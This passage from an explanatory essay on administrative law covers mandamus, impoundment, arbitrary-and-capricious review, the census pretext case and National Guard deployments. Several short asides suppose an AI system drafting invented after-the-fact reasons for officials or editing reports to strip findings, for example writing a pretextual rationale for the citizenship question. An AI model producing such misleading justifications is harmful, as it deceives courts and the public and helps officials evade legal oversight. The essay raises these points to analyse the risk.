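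The American Hospital Association sued HHS in 2014. HHS argued that courts could not intervene because handling appeals was discretionary. In its 2016 decision, the D.C. Circuit agreed that HHS had discretion over how to decide each appeal and organize the work, but said the statute gave it no choice about deciding on time, which was all the hospitals were asking for. HHS also argued that a hospital could skip to the next level if a judge was late. The court thought this might be adequate for an occasional late case, but not when virtually every case was late and the next level rarely held hearings. The Fourth Circuit disagreed about the statute the same year in *Cumberland Cnty. Hosp. v. Burwell* (2016), concluding that it does not guarantee a hearing within 90 days, even though it uses the word "shall" and specifies the number of days.

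In December 2016, Judge James Boasberg of the federal trial court ordered HHS to clear the backlog by the end of 2020. He set a target for each of the four years and let HHS choose the methods. HHS objected that it could meet the targets only by settling claims in bulk without checking their merit, which it said the Medicare statute forbids.

The D.C. Circuit set the order aside in August 2017, when 607,402 appeals were waiting. Judge Robert Wilkins began his opinion with the maxim "Ought implies can", which he traced to Immanuel Kant. A court may not order an official to break the law, so before ordering him to meet a target, it has to find that he can do so lawfully. HHS's figures gave serious reason to doubt that it could. Its judges could by then review about 90,000 appeals a year, but at least 200,000 new ones had arrived each year even when HHS suspended most of the audits.

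The American Hospital Association (2017) highlighted a passage in the ruling that puts a "heavy burden" on HHS to prove that compliance is impossible, so that an agency cannot shirk its duties because of "mere difficulty or inconvenience". Wilkins doubted that HHS had done all it could to reduce the appeals coming from its auditors.

The case changed in March 2018, when Congress gave HHS $182.3 million for the appeals and HHS projected that it could eliminate the backlog in fiscal year 2022. In *American Hospital Association v. Azar* (2018), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Boasberg ordered HHS to meet that projection. Starting from 426,594 appeals, HHS had to cut the backlog by 19% by the end of fiscal year 2019, 49% by the end of 2020 and 75% by the end of 2021, and eliminate it by the end of 2022. HHS could hardly argue that meeting its own forecast was impossible,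 though it could return to court if Congress cut its funding. Boasberg refused to order HHS even to keep its existing programs for reducing the backlog, in case it found better ones.

HHS nearly met the final deadline. The American Hospital Association (2022) reported in September that 19,802 appeals remained. Policy & Medicine's *HHS Significantly Reduces Backlog of Medicare Appeals Pending before OMHA* (2023) recounts that the court then reset the target to a 98% reduction by the end of March 2023. HHS had cut the backlog by 99.8% when it reported in April, and the court dissolved its order, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The order's effect is hard to separate from that of the new money from Congress, because HHS had forecast roughly this result from the money alone. But the order did make it harder for HHS to let the schedule slip once other work seemed more urgent.

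### Duties to spend money

Impoundment is a president's withholding of money that Congress has provided. President Richard Nixon had the Environmental Protection Agency allot less to cities for sewage treatment than Congress had authorized. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the statute gave the agency's head no power to allot less than the full sums. Nixon's own Justice Department had already rejected a general power to impound. In a 1969 memorandum, William Rehnquist, a lawyer there who later became Chief Justice, wrote that such a power was "supported by neither reason nor precedent". Kavanaugh quoted the memorandum in the Yucca Mountain case.

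Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funding can propose a rescission and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it. If Congress has not agreed by then, he has to release the money. Officials may still have plenty of discretion over where it goes. Congress often appropriates a lump sum, as it did for the health research agency whose grants GAO examined in its 7 October 2026 decision, *Department of Health and Human Services*. An official with a lump sum can choose one research project over another, but she cannot let the money lapse because she dislikes the program.

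President Trump has twice used a pocket rescission, a proposal to cancel funding made so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. In 2025 he withheld $4.9 billion in foreign aid this way, the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years. The Supreme Court declined to block it, and the president's authority over foreign affairs weighed heavily in the decision, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, an Associated Press report. In its brief, provisional emergency order, the Court indicated that the Impoundment Control Act probably prevented the aid groups from using the APA to make the government spend the money, and that they probably could not get mandamus either.

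The second came on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House of Representatives away until after the November election. NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026) reported that it covered $810 million in domestic spending, including $567 million for programs serving refugees, asylum recipients and other non-citizens. The administration said it no longer needed the funds because fewer people were crossing the border illegally.

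The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog that works for Congress, concluded four days later that the president could not withhold the money past its expiry date. Its review, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, went to Congress on 29 September. GAO has the better reading, although the Act supports the president in one respect, because it sets no deadline for sending a proposal. Under the Act, the president must release the money if Congress does nothing, whereas a pocket rescission would let the money expire. Representative Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, has sponsored a bill that would make the White House release funds at least 90 days before they expire. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said that many senators agreed with some of the cuts but that he expected the courts to have the final word on the method.

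GAO cannot order anyone to pay. It was still issuing decisions under the Act in October 2026, including *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, on the EPA's Community Change Grants.

A case from Louisiana is much simpler, because a court had already set the sum. In 1998 New Orleans imposed penalties and collection fees on people who paid their property taxes late, and the state's Supreme Court later held the penalties unconstitutional. In April 2024 a trial court set the refund at $8,284,084.51. The city neither appealed nor paid. On 10 September 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq, a state appeals court upheld a mandamus order requiring the city to pay.

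The city argued that it could pay judgments only from money set aside for them, so its legislators could choose whether to pay. That is the ordinary rule in Louisiana, but the state constitution also guarantees "a complete and adequate remedy for the prompt recovery of an illegal tax". The court held that a taxpayer has not recovered the tax until the judgment is paid. The city spent $2 million a year on judgments, paying the oldest first. At that rate, the refund alone would have taken more than four years of payments.

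### Where the remedy fails

Mandamus works only if someone can bring the case. A person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can put right. The New Orleans taxpayers had standing because the city was holding their money, but someone who only wants the government to obey the budget does not. Even a person with a real injury may lack a right to sue, as the aid groups found in 2025. The Impoundment Control Act lets the head of GAO sue for the release of money, but only after giving Congress 25 days' notice while it is in session, which is too late if the money expires in five days. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes the law on federal spending as "often exempt from judicial review".

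Lawsuits are also slow. The hospitals sued in 2014, and the backlog lasted until 2023. The late result was still useful because HHS could decide the old appeals. But if an appropriation expires before a court rules, there may be no money left to release.

Courts are reluctant to give orders to a president personally. In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), the Supreme Court refused to stop President Andrew Johnson from carrying out two statutes that Mississippi considered unconstitutional. The Court left open whether a president could be ordered to perform a purely ministerial duty. The APA does not settle the question, because the Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under it. Judges usually avoid the question by addressing the order to a subordinate, such as the Postmaster General in Kendall's case. They can do this whenever a subordinate has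 the duty or carries out the president's instruction.

An official may also ignore the order. A judge can hold him in contempt and fine or jail him, but federal judges rely on marshals, who work for the executive branch, to enforce those penalties. Most officials comply long before that. When they don't, the outcome depends largely on their staff. In the Yucca Mountain case, Judge Raymond Randolph wrote separately to describe how the Commission's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, had ordered staff to end the review and remove key findings from their reports. Jaczko needed people to carry out those instructions, and he would have needed fewer if an AI system had edited reports on request.

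## When a lawful power is abused

A judge can ask a county clerk how he decided how many people to put at the counter, but she cannot set the number herself. Most of the law on abuse of discretion consists of ways to test an official's reasoning without substituting the judge's own preference.

The main federal test is in the Administrative Procedure Act, at 5 U.S.C. § 706(2)(A). It requires courts to overturn agency actions they find "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Judges rarely distinguish between the three quoted terms, and lawyers call the whole inquiry arbitrary-and-capricious review. Other paragraphs of section 706(2) cover agencies that violate the Constitution, exceed their statutory authority or skip a required procedure.

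A court that finds an abuse usually sends the matter back to the agency, which may make the same choice again if it can justify it properly. Even an official who loses in court therefore usually keeps the power to decide.

### The four grounds in *State Farm*

Courts still take their list of defects from Justice Byron White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). An agency's rule is normally arbitrary and capricious on any of four grounds:

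- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. For example, a safety agency approves a brake design because the factory is in a powerful senator's state.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. For example, it licenses a dam without asking whether the valley below could flood.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had. For example, it closes a well as contaminated when every test came back clean.
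- Its explanation is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion. For example, it predicts that closing half its offices will shorten the queues at the rest.

*State Farm* concerned a 1977 Department of Transportation rule that required carmakers to phase in restraints that work without any action by the passenger, either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The department's safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA withdrew the requirement. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly belts that drivers could detach and leave detached. NHTSA doubted that the safety benefit would justify a cost of about $1 billion.

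All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had erred on airbags. The agency still believed airbags worked, so a weakness in the belts was a reason to stop accepting them, but not an obvious reason to drop the whole requirement. Yet it had not written one sentence about requiring airbags alone. In court, the industry's lawyers suggested reasons it might have had, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. White refused to consider these reasons because they were not the agency's own. He added that an agency need not discuss every alternative anyone can think of, but airbags were already part of the rule NHTSA was repealing.

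The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the buyers were not typical and the cars also would not start with the belt undone. White accepted that this was a matter for the agency's expertise, but he thought it had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it. The 20% to 50% of motorists who wore belts some of the time might well leave automatic ones attached.

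Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, considered NHTSA's explanation "by no means a model" but adequate. The agency had predicted a small increase in belt use and judged that the increase was not worth the money. That seems to be an answer, even if a thin one, and White comes close to telling the agency what to infer from its own data when he argues from inertia. The airbag ruling avoids this problem because the agency had given no reasoning for a judge to second-guess.

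Pierce (2026) describes *State Farm* as imposing a demanding version of the duty to explain. Having to explain a decision can also change it. The Court ordered only further consideration, but the Secretary of Transportation then adopted a standard that phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief.

### Changing course

Rehnquist wrote that a change of administration brought about by voters is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise its programs, within the limits Congress has set. White agreed that an agency may change its view of the public interest even if circumstances stay the same, as long as it supplies a reasoned analysis. They left some doubt about how much better the new policy has to be than the old one.

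The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long tolerated a single, passing swear word on television, but it changed its policy and found two broadcasts of an awards show indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), in an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia. Under the ruling, an agency has to show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for a new policy that the statute allows. It does not have to prove that those reasons are better than the reasons for the old policy. It owes a more detailed explanation when the new policy contradicts facts it found earlier or when people have seriously relied on the old one.

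A new county clerk who closes the counter over lunch therefore does not have to show that her predecessor was wrong to keep it open. But if her predecessor found that most deeds arrive at lunchtime, she should explain why she thinks otherwise. An AI system that objected to every departure from past practice would hold her to a standard that the law does not impose.

People who lose under a new decision often say that the agency changed the rules on them. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids made this argument after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to let them sell their products. They said its guidance had led them to expect that it would accept less rigorous scientific evidence than it later demanded. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the refusals were consistent enough with the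 guidance that the FDA had no change to explain on that point. The FDA had also called the companies' marketing plans critical and then declined to read them. The justices sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether that had made any difference, because judges must consider under section 706 whether an error did harm.

Officials sometimes find better reasons after they have acted. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a program that allowed roughly 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children to stay and work. She relied on the Attorney General's view that the program was illegal. A judge found her explanation inadequate, and nine months after Duke's decision her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum with additional policy reasons.

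In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), Chief Justice John Roberts declined to consider the reasons Nielsen had added. Nielsen could have explained Duke's reasons more fully or made a new decision for new reasons. She chose to stand by the old decision, so the Court judged it on the reasons Duke had given at the time. Those reasons were inadequate because the Attorney General's objection concerned work permits and other benefits, and Duke had not considered withdrawing these while continuing to protect people from deportation. *Responding to Alternatives* connects this part of the ruling to the *State Farm* principle that an agency must respond to alternatives. Duke had also ignored the people who had enrolled in degrees or started businesses because they expected to stay.

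Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that courts had developed the rule to stop lawyers from inventing reasons during litigation, whereas Nielsen was the head of the department. But the rule is useful for officials too, even when their power is not in doubt, as nobody on the Court doubted that the department could end DACA. An official who writes after losing in court has a motive to supply whatever the judge found missing, and readers cannot easily tell whether the new reasons influenced anyone. AI makes that problem worse, since a language model can draft plausible reasons for almost any past decision in seconds. If an official asks such a system to strengthen the explanation for something she decided last year, it should find out whether she wants to explain the old decision or make a new one, because new reasons belong only in a new decision.

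### Reading the statute and using the power

All of this assumes that the official had the power. Section 706 requires the court to "decide all relevant questions of law". From 1984, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, judges nevertheless accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading themselves.

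Agencies still have discretion after *Loper Bright*, because the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency a choice. Chief Justice Roberts mentioned statutes that let an agency define a term or that use flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". Under such statutes, the judge decides where the delegated power ends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it.

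The manganese law in *Work v. Rives* raised both kinds of question. If Congress had not made the Secretary's decision final, a judge today would probably decide for herself whether money spent on "property" included money spent on land. She would let the Secretary decide what payment was "just and equitable", unless he decided it arbitrarily.

Bolinder (2026) warns judges against going straight to *State Farm* and reviewing how an agency used its authority before they have identified the grant of that authority and its breadth. The order matters because good reasoning cannot enlarge a power. A Florida clerk who wrote a careful, well-evidenced memo on why a deed looks forged would still have no power to refuse it.

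Courts can defer very strongly to officials who act within their lawful power. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railroads, approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Board's environmental impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit still found it inadequate, because the Board had said too little about the extra oil drilling in Utah and refining elsewhere that the line would lead to.

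The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The vote was 8–0, according to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), a summary from an environmental law publisher. The Court held that the D.C. Circuit had failed to give the Board "substantial deference" and had misread NEPA, which does not require an agency to study projects separate in time and place from the one under review. Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that judges should not micromanage an agency's choices about the breadth and depth of its review, as long as they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness.

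Commentators disagree about how new this principle is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) suggests that the Court may have clarified the standard, modified it or invented one. Glicksman (2025) is plainly unconvinced that the principle is old, and the subtitle of his *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* begins "All of a Sudden, Sweeping Deference". The ruling contrasts strikingly with *Loper Bright*, decided less than a year earlier. The two are compatible in principle, because *Loper Bright* concerns what a statute means and *Seven County* mostly concerns how much detail to put in a study. But the Court, uncomfortably, treated the limits of the study as both a question of law and a matter for the Board, so an agency's lawyers now have a good reason to describe as many questions as they can as matters of scope and detail.

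*Seven County* is also easier to reconcile with *State Farm* than its tone suggests. NHTSA ignored an option within its own rule, whereas the Board had discussed the drilling and refining, though more briefly than the D.C. Circuit wanted, and had no authority over either.

### The census citizenship question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department wanted better block-level data on citizens of voting age to enforce the Voting Rights Act's ban on diluting minority votes. States, cities and immigrant groups sued, fearing that noncitizens would avoid the census and that the places where they lived would lose federal money and seats in Congress. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled on the challenge in stages and sided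 with Ross at every stage except the last.

The Court first found that the Constitution and the census statute allowed the Secretary to ask about citizenship. Congress tells him to take the census "in such form and content as he may determine", and every census from 1820 to 2000 except one had asked at least some people about citizenship or birthplace. The government argued that his choice was exempt from review, but the Court reserves that exemption for a few kinds of decision and did not extend it to the census.

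The Census Act also requires the Secretary to use existing government records instead of direct questions as far as possible, provided the records yield the statistics he needs. Ross had concluded that they would not, because they were missing for more than 10% of the population, and the Court accepted his conclusion.

The next issue was the evidence. Ross had overruled his own experts at the Census Bureau, who recommended using records alone and building a statistical model to estimate the citizenship of the roughly 35 million people who had none. With a question on the form, the Bureau would have to estimate citizenship for only 13.8 million people, but about 9.5 million answers would conflict with the records. The Bureau was confident that its model would give better data, but it had not yet built the model and admitted that it would probably never have a fully adequate way to check it.

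The Bureau also predicted that the question would cut response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%. It based this on earlier surveys, in which noncitizens' response rates had dropped more than citizens' when the form asked about citizenship. Ross answered that those forms had also asked more than 45 other questions, any of which might have lowered response rates. Justice Stephen Breyer and three colleagues would have held his decision unreasonable. Roberts, writing for a different five-justice majority, held that the Act lets the Secretary, not the Bureau, choose between reasonable options when the evidence is uncertain.

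If the case had ended there, the question would have gone on the form. But the plaintiffs had also obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, after Ross filed a second memo admitting that he had raised the idea with the Justice Department before it made any request. The documents showed how the request came about:

- Ross began working to restore the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that time mentions the Voting Rights Act.
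- His policy director did not know why he wanted it, but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale".
- The director first tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Act.
- The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division showed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General himself.
- Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter in which the Justice Department asked Commerce for the data.
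- The Justice Department then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting it.

Roberts concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". A stated reason that is not the real one is called a pretext. He sent the decision back to the Commerce Department, with the votes of the four justices who had just disagreed with him about the evidence. He was the only justice who joined both parts of the ruling.

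His opinion leaves officials a good deal of freedom. They may take office already wanting a policy, look for allies and have lawyers work out a legal basis for it. They may be influenced by politics and keep some of their reasons to themselves. A court may not reject an adequate stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones. Ross's decision failed because the Voting Rights Act was the only reason he gave, and the documents showed that it did not explain what he had done. The Court reached this conclusion without identifying his real reason, which it did not need to know.

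Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He invoked the presumption of regularity, under which courts start by assuming that officials acted lawfully and in good faith. Political opponents can easily accuse an official of bad motives, he wrote, and lawsuits could become endless searches through internal papers. That danger is real, and the majority guarded against it by keeping the ordinary rule that judges look behind the official explanation only on a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The majority was still right on these documents, because if officials could satisfy the duty to explain with an invented reason, judges would be examining an argument that had nothing to do with the decision.

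SCOTUSblog noted that Ross could still try again, but the government had told the justices it had to finish the form by the end of that month. In July 2019 the administration gave up on the question. The Congressional Research Service (2019) thought this probably ended the pending lawsuits.

An AI system could now do the policy director's job. If asked to find the best rationale for a citizenship question, it could produce a dozen, and there would be nothing wrong with that if Ross then chose one he believed. It would be a problem if the system were asked to write that the Justice Department's needs had prompted the decision, when its own files showed months of work before the Justice Department had asked for anything. A careful assistant would point out the mismatch and offer to state the actual reason. But Roberts wrote that no single step in the process stood out as improper. Often a system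 would see only one step, such as a request to tidy up a draft letter about voting data, and would have no good reason to be suspicious.

### How English and German law sort abuses

English judges developed their categories from the common law, without a general statute like the Administrative Procedure Act. The best-known case is *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). A town let a cinema open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under fifteen, even with a parent. The statute let the town impose any conditions it thought fit. The cinema company challenged this condition as unreasonable and lost. In the Court of Appeal's leading judgment, Lord Greene said that a court could step in only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. As an example of such a decision, he borrowed the dismissal of a teacher for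 having red hair.

*Wednesbury* unreasonableness resembles the implausibility ground in *State Farm*, and claimants rarely succeed on it alone. Lord Greene noted that the case of the teacher dismissed for her red hair could fall under several grounds, because whoever dismissed her also considered something irrelevant and probably acted in bad faith.

*Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968) deals with improper purpose. Dairy farmers in south-east England complained that the national milk board paid them too little. A statute let the minister refer such complaints to a committee of investigation but did not specify when he should. He refused, and a letter from his department suggested this was partly because people would expect him to act on the committee's report if it agreed with the farmers. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that Parliament had given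 him the power to promote the policy of the Act, so he could not use it to spare himself embarrassment and had to reconsider the complaint on proper grounds. He then referred it, and the committee found for the farmers, but he declined to follow its advice, as the law allowed.

The purpose of a power thus limits even a choice that the statute seems to leave open. A court has to infer that purpose from the Act as a whole, which gives judges some room to find the purpose they prefer. The *Padfield* approach works best when the official's aim is plainly unrelated to the statute's purpose, as when a clerk closes the counter to inconvenience a rival's lawyer.

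English common law also imposes no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes do and judges have added exceptions. An official who gives no reasons is therefore safer in England than in an American court applying *State Farm*. But in *Padfield* the judges warned that a court may infer that a minister had no good reason for his decision if all the known facts point the other way and he doesn't explain it.

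German law has the tidiest scheme. Section 40 of its Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to use its discretion in line with the power's purpose and within the legal limits. German lawyers derive three types of error from this rule.

An authority fails to use its discretion if it does not realize that it has a choice, or never makes one. An official who writes "the law obliges me to refuse", when the statute says she "may" refuse, has made this error even if refusing was sensible. An official who adopts a machine's output without considering the case may make the same error. Duke's decision on DACA looks similar, since Roberts doubted that she understood how much discretion she had.

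An authority exceeds its discretion if it picks a result that the law does not allow, such as a fine of €800 under a statute with a maximum of €500. It misuses its discretion if it picks a permitted result but relies on an irrelevant factor, pursues a purpose foreign to the statute, or fails to weigh something that mattered. A fine of €400 for littering is within the limit, but an official who sets it that high because the litterer once complained about her has misused the power. Ross's pretext would probably count as misuse too, although a German court would focus on what he had actually weighed.

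German courts accept late reasons more readily. Under section 114 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an authority may supplement its reasons during the lawsuit, but it may not exercise for the first time a discretion it had overlooked. Under that rule, a court might have been more willing to consider Nielsen's memorandum than the American courts were.

Sometimes the facts leave only one lawful choice. German lawyers call this a reduction of discretion to zero. Police can ordinarily decide which dangers to deal with, but if a balcony is about to fall on a busy pavement and nobody else can act, they have to close the pavement. The Federal Administrative Court recognized the idea in 1960, in a case brought by a man whose neighbor ran a coal business with a band saw in a residential area. He had a right to a proper decision from the building authority, and the court said a severe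 enough nuisance or danger could leave the authority no lawful option except to intervene. A German court can then order the authority to take that specific action. If more than one lawful option remains, the court orders the authority to decide again and follow the court's view of the law.

A discretionary choice can thus become a fixed duty without any change to the statute. An AI system that classified powers once, by looking for "shall" and "may", would miss this. But an AI system should set a high threshold for concluding that a choice has become a duty, because people who feel strongly about a decision tend to believe that only one answer is possible. The Census Bureau's recommendation was well argued, but Ross could still lawfully reject it.

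### What each kind of abuse takes to prove

Some abuses can be identified from the statute and the decision alone, while others can be identified only by reading the file behind the decision. Supporting an accusation of pretext usually requires evidence of what people said and did before anyone wrote down the official reasons.

| Ground | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the power | A fine above the legal maximum | The statute and the decision |
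| Failing to use discretion | "The law obliges me to refuse", under a statute that says "may" | The stated reasons, or proof that nobody considered the case |
| Irrelevant factor or improper purpose | The minister in *Padfield* avoiding embarrassment | The aims of the statute, plus letters, timing or a pattern of decisions that reveal the official's aim |
| Ignoring an important matter | NHTSA and the airbags-only option | The stated reasons, and proof that the matter was important and within view |
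| Contradicting the evidence | Closing a clean well as contaminated | The data the official had at the time |
| Unexplained change of position | Dropping a policy without acknowledging it | The old policy, the new reasons, and any earlier findings or serious reliance |
| Reasons supplied too late (US) | Nielsen's additions to Duke's decision | The dates of the decision and of each reason |
| Pretext | The census citizenship question | A strong showing, usually from internal records, that the stated reason does not explain the decision |
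| Extreme unreasonableness | Dismissing a teacher for red hair | The decision itself, if no reasonable official could defend it |
| Refusing the only lawful choice | Leaving a pavement open under a falling balcony | Facts that rule out every alternative |

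## Choices the courts will not examine

Proving one of these abuses in court requires a judge who is willing to examine the decision. American judges decline to examine some official choices at all, so a choice can be illegal without any court ruling that it is.

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts one group of agency actions from judicial review, those "committed to agency discretion by law" (section 701(a)(2)), even though it also tells courts to overturn abuses of discretion. The Supreme Court reconciles the two provisions by treating an action as unreviewable when the law behind it gives judges no standard for evaluating it.

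### No law to apply

The Court first described the exemption in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), after the Secretary of Transportation approved a highway through a park in Memphis. It called the exemption very narrow and limited it to statutes so broad that a judge has "no law to apply". The highway statute did not qualify because it forbade the Secretary to fund a road through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative, and a judge could check whether he had looked for one.

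Judges usually presume that they can review an agency's decision, but they presume that they can't when the agency decides not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop Texas and Oklahoma from using drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court applied this presumption to the refusal. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh how likely it is to win, what else its staff could be doing and how a case fits its priorities. It also noted that an agency usually isn't coercing anyone when it declines to act.

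The Court did not decide whether the states were misusing the drugs. It said Congress can rebut the presumption by writing guidelines for enforcement, and it left open what would happen if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it abandoned its duties.

Judges also let agencies decide how to divide lump sums from Congress. The Indian Health Service ended a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest and moved the resources to a national effort. Congress had known about the program but had never written it into a statute. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), a unanimous Court held that the Service could reallocate the money without judicial review, as long as the money went to purposes the law allowed.

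*Webster v. Doe* (1988) shows how an official could violate a statute and escape review. The CIA had dismissed an employee after he told the agency that he was gay. A statute let the agency's Director dismiss any employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States. Because that wording left the decision to the Director's judgment, the Court would not review a claim that he had misused the statute. It let the employee pursue his constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them.

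Suppose a Director dismisses an analyst to make room for his nephew. The Director has violated the statute, because he never judged that the dismissal served the interests of the United States. But under *Webster* the analyst can challenge the dismissal in court only on constitutional grounds.

Courts sometimes leave an official's choice unexamined because the plaintiff lacks standing. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told immigration officers to concentrate on suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently crossed the border illegally. Texas and Louisiana sued, because under two statutes the government "shall" arrest certain other noncitizens. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court ruled 8–1 that the states had no standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, reasoned that people ordinarily have no legally recognized interest in someone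 else's prosecution. He noted that five administrations in a row had lacked the resources to arrest everyone the statutes covered. He also wrote that the Court took no position on whether the government was obeying the statutes.

### When the President makes the decision

The holding in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* that the president is not an "agency" can also limit judicial review of his subordinates' work. Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the Commerce Department counted federal employees stationed abroad, most of them military, in their home states. The Department only reported the figures, and the president sent the final apportionment to Congress. Because the decision was his, the Court would not consider whether it was arbitrary and capricious, though it did consider whether it was constitutional.

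*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) took this further. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, claiming that the Navy and an independent commission had broken the procedures Congress set for choosing which bases to close. The commission's list had no effect until the President approved it, and the statute did not limit his reasons for approving or rejecting it. The Court therefore would not examine his decision, and it never ruled on whether the Navy and the commission had followed the procedures.

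Specter also argued that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute automatically violates the Constitution, but the Court disagreed. It was willing to assume that people could sometimes sue a president for breaking a statute, but it held that they could not when the statute left the choice to him.

### Who decides whether there is an emergency

Many statutes give a president a power only if some fact is true. A judge then has to ask what fact the statute requires and who decides whether it is true. These questions became urgent in 2025, when President Trump took command of several states' National Guards, the part-time soldiers who normally serve under a governor. Section 12406 of Title 10 allows this if there is an invasion, a rebellion or a danger of either, or if the President is "unable" to execute federal law with the "regular forces".

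The government relied on *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, had ignored a call to serve in the War of 1812. A court-martial fined him $96, and he sued over the property an official then seized. Justice Joseph Story held that the power to decide whether the emergency had arisen "belongs exclusively to the President". He thought an army could not function if every soldier weighed the evidence for himself, and noted that the evidence might include secrets. If a president abused the power, the remedies were elections and a watchful Congress.

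Mott was a soldier resisting an order during a real war. A governor who asks a judge for a ruling does not threaten military discipline in the same way, so *Martin* need not bar his lawsuit. But the history gives the government some support. Congress had once let the President call out the militia against resistance to the law only after a federal judge certified that the resistance was too strong for the ordinary authorities. It dropped that requirement in the 1795 act, which Story was applying.

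In June 2025 Trump ordered 4,000 members of the California Guard into federal service after protests, some of them violent, against immigration raids in Los Angeles. Judge Charles Breyer ordered him to return control to Governor Gavin Newsom. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put Breyer's order on hold in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). The judges rejected the government's main argument, that no court could review the decision, as Reason (2025) reported. But they held that their review had to be "highly deferential". They would accept the President's finding if it was a "colorable", or plausible, assessment of the facts and law "within a range of honest judgment".

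The panel conceded that the text of section 12406 does not make the President the sole judge of whether its conditions exist. It still deferred to him because of *Martin* and the cases that followed, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law professors' blog that criticized the ruling. The phrase about honest judgment comes from *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), which a Texas governor lost after using troops to limit oil production, so the standard does not guarantee that the executive wins.

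Deferential review makes a court depend heavily on the government's account of events. In Portland, Oregon, Judge Karin Immergut found the President's reasons for calling up the National Guard "simply untethered to the facts". In October 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied the deferential standard and concluded that he had probably acted lawfully. The Justice Department later admitted that some of the data behind that ruling were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). A separate opinion in the California case, *Newsom v. Trump*, objected that the panel had mostly deferred to the President's own view of whether he was acting legally.

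The courts in Illinois were less accommodating. On 4 October 2025 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard, citing attacks on immigration officers around Chicago. The district judge gave Trump's finding no deference and blocked the deployment. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, thought the evidence insufficient even under a deferential standard.

The U.S. Supreme Court then ruled against the President in *Trump v. Illinois* (23 December 2025) without reviewing his finding. It concluded that "regular forces" probably meant the military, not civilian officers. A president would therefore have to be unable to execute the laws with the military, which makes sense only where the military may lawfully execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids the military to execute the laws unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it.

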